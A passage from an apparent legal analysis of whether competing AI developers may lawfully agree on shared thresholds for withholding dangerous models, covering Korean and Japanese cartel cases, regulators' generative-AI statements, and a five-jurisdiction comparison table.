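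Two Korean cases involving government guidance had different outcomes. In 2005 the KFTC fined the telephone company KT more than 100 billion won for agreeing on local call charges with a smaller rival, although the communications ministry had urged the companies to avoid excessive competition. In 2014, however, the Supreme Court sided with makers of soju, a popular spirit, who had met one another and raised prices at similar times. The tax authority was effectively controlling prices through the market leader. The Court thought the similar increases could have resulted from that control and from companies following the leader, so they did not prove an agreement. Government guidance can therefore defeat a claim that companies agreed, much as it might in an American case based on parallel conduct.

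### Japan's oil cartels and the purpose of an agreement

Japan's Antimonopoly Act forbids firms from restricting one another's business in a way that substantially restrains competition "contrary to the public interest". Its stated purposes, in the text published by Japanese Law Translation, include protecting consumers and the democratic and wholesome development of the economy. These phrases give Japanese courts somewhat more room than American courts have to consider why firms acted.

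The leading Japanese cases come from the oil crisis of the 1970s, when the trade ministry was closely supervising oil companies. In 1984 the Supreme Court upheld most of the convictions in a case about agreed price increases. It accepted that cooperating with proper administrative guidance might not be illegal, but found that the companies had made their own agreement on prices. It also said that an agreement restraining competition might, in exceptional cases, be consistent with the ultimate purpose of the Antimonopoly Act.

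In a related 1980 case, the oil companies' trade association had allocated the amount of crude oil that each refiner could process. The Tokyo High Court found that this broke the law but acquitted the defendants, because the ministry's involvement had given them good reason to think that it was legal. AI executives could not rely on that ruling with much confidence, because the Japan Fair Trade Commission (JFTC) has since issued guidelines on the subject. Its 1994 *Guidelines Concerning Administrative Guidance under the Antimonopoly Act* explain that a ministry's guidance does not exempt companies from the act. Japan's health ministry (厚生労働省, 2009) sent the guidelines to prefectures and reminded them to consider the act before giving guidance on the price of care equipment.

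塚田 (Tsukada), a Japan Fair Trade Commission official writing in a personal capacity, explains in *独占禁止法違反行為における行為の意図・目的についての試論* that the commission does not have to prove intent before ordering firms to stop anticompetitive conduct, but that a court has treated the firms' purpose as one factor. A 1997 judgment about toy guns is probably the most useful for AI developers. A manufacturers' association had limited the power of its members' airguns for safety and asked shops not to stock a non-member's guns. The Tokyo District Court accepted that the safety standard was reasonable but still awarded damages for the boycott, because members had been selling guns that broke the same standard.

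### What the authorities have said about AI

*Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* (Vestager, Cardell and colleagues, 2024) is the main statement that European and British enforcers have made together with the US agencies. Published on 23 July 2024, it sets out principles of fair dealing, interoperability and choice, but does not discuss whether rivals may cooperate on safety. The enforcers raised concerns about chips, data and large companies' hold over smaller developers, and warned that algorithms could let competitors share sensitive information or fix prices. They came closest to discussing safety when they promised to examine any claim that interoperability requires sacrifices of privacy or security. Developers could expect similar scepticism if they said that security required them to exclude a competitor.

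The signatories also wrote that their decisions would remain "sovereign and independent". Approval from the US Justice Department would therefore not bind the Commission or the CMA. Korea and Japan did not sign the statement. The reports on generative AI by the KFTC (December 2024) and the JFTC (June 2025) dealt mainly with access to resources, partnerships and the conduct of large companies, and gave no rules for safety agreements.

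The Japan Fair Trade Commission came closer in November 2025, although it was writing about economic security. Japanese businesses had complained, as American AI developers do, that cautious lawyers made them afraid to talk to one another. The commission's *Casebook on Economic Security and the Antimonopoly Act* (2025) responds with its views on 15 hypothetical cases. In one, manufacturers discuss, either directly or through a ministry, which technologies they should keep from leaking abroad. The commission generally sees no problem with this. But if the manufacturers jointly decide the content or level of their technology in a way that harms competition, they may have formed a "technology-restriction cartel".

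Developers could use the first half of that answer to justify discussing which abilities are dangerous, but the second half is a warning against agreeing on how capable their models may become.

In another case, manufacturers divide scarce products among customers according to a ministry's plan. The commission would accept this only if the ministry itself decided the plan, in an emergency comparable to the supply disruption after a major earthquake, and only while the shortage remained severe. A pause would most resemble this case if it had a fixed trigger, an official in charge and an immediate end once the danger passed, but the manufacturers are trying to get products to customers rather than withhold them.

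Companies can ask the Japan Fair Trade Commission (JFTC) about their own plans in advance. City-Yuwa (2026), a Japanese law firm, describes the JFTC's formal prior consultation as part of Japan's version of a no-action letter system, and notes that the JFTC publishes the company's name, the question and the answer. The European Commission can also give informal guidance on new questions. It did so in July 2025 for port operators that wanted to cooperate on buying electric equipment, which suggests that it would at least consider a detailed request about AI testing.

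### The Seoul clause under five laws

The table compares the Seoul clause on withholding models, under which each company sets its own threshold, with a version in which competing developers agree on a common threshold.

| Law | Each company sets its own threshold | Rivals agree on a shared threshold | What the government's invitation changes | Strongest protection available in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
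| United States | Low risk, because harm is hard to show | Rule of reason for an independent safety standard, possibly per se if rivals use it to hold each other back | No immunity | An act of Congress |
| European Union | Low risk | Judged by its effects if it is a genuine standard, otherwise a restriction by object that needs exemption | May reduce a fine | A binding EU law that requires the threshold |
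| United Kingdom | Low risk | Much the same as in the EU | May reduce a fine | A minister's exclusion order |
| Korea | Lawful if each company really decides alone | Illegal in principle if it restrains competition, even if it matches a ministry's suggestion | May explain parallel conduct or reduce a fine | A statute that permits the agreement |
| Japan | Low risk | Possibly a technology-restriction cartel, but a reasonable safety purpose may help | No exemption | A specific statutory exemption |

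A developer that releases a model worldwide would need the shared threshold to be lawful in all five places. It could try to limit the agreement to countries where it had legal protection, but customers elsewhere would then get the model despite the danger that had led the companies to withhold it.
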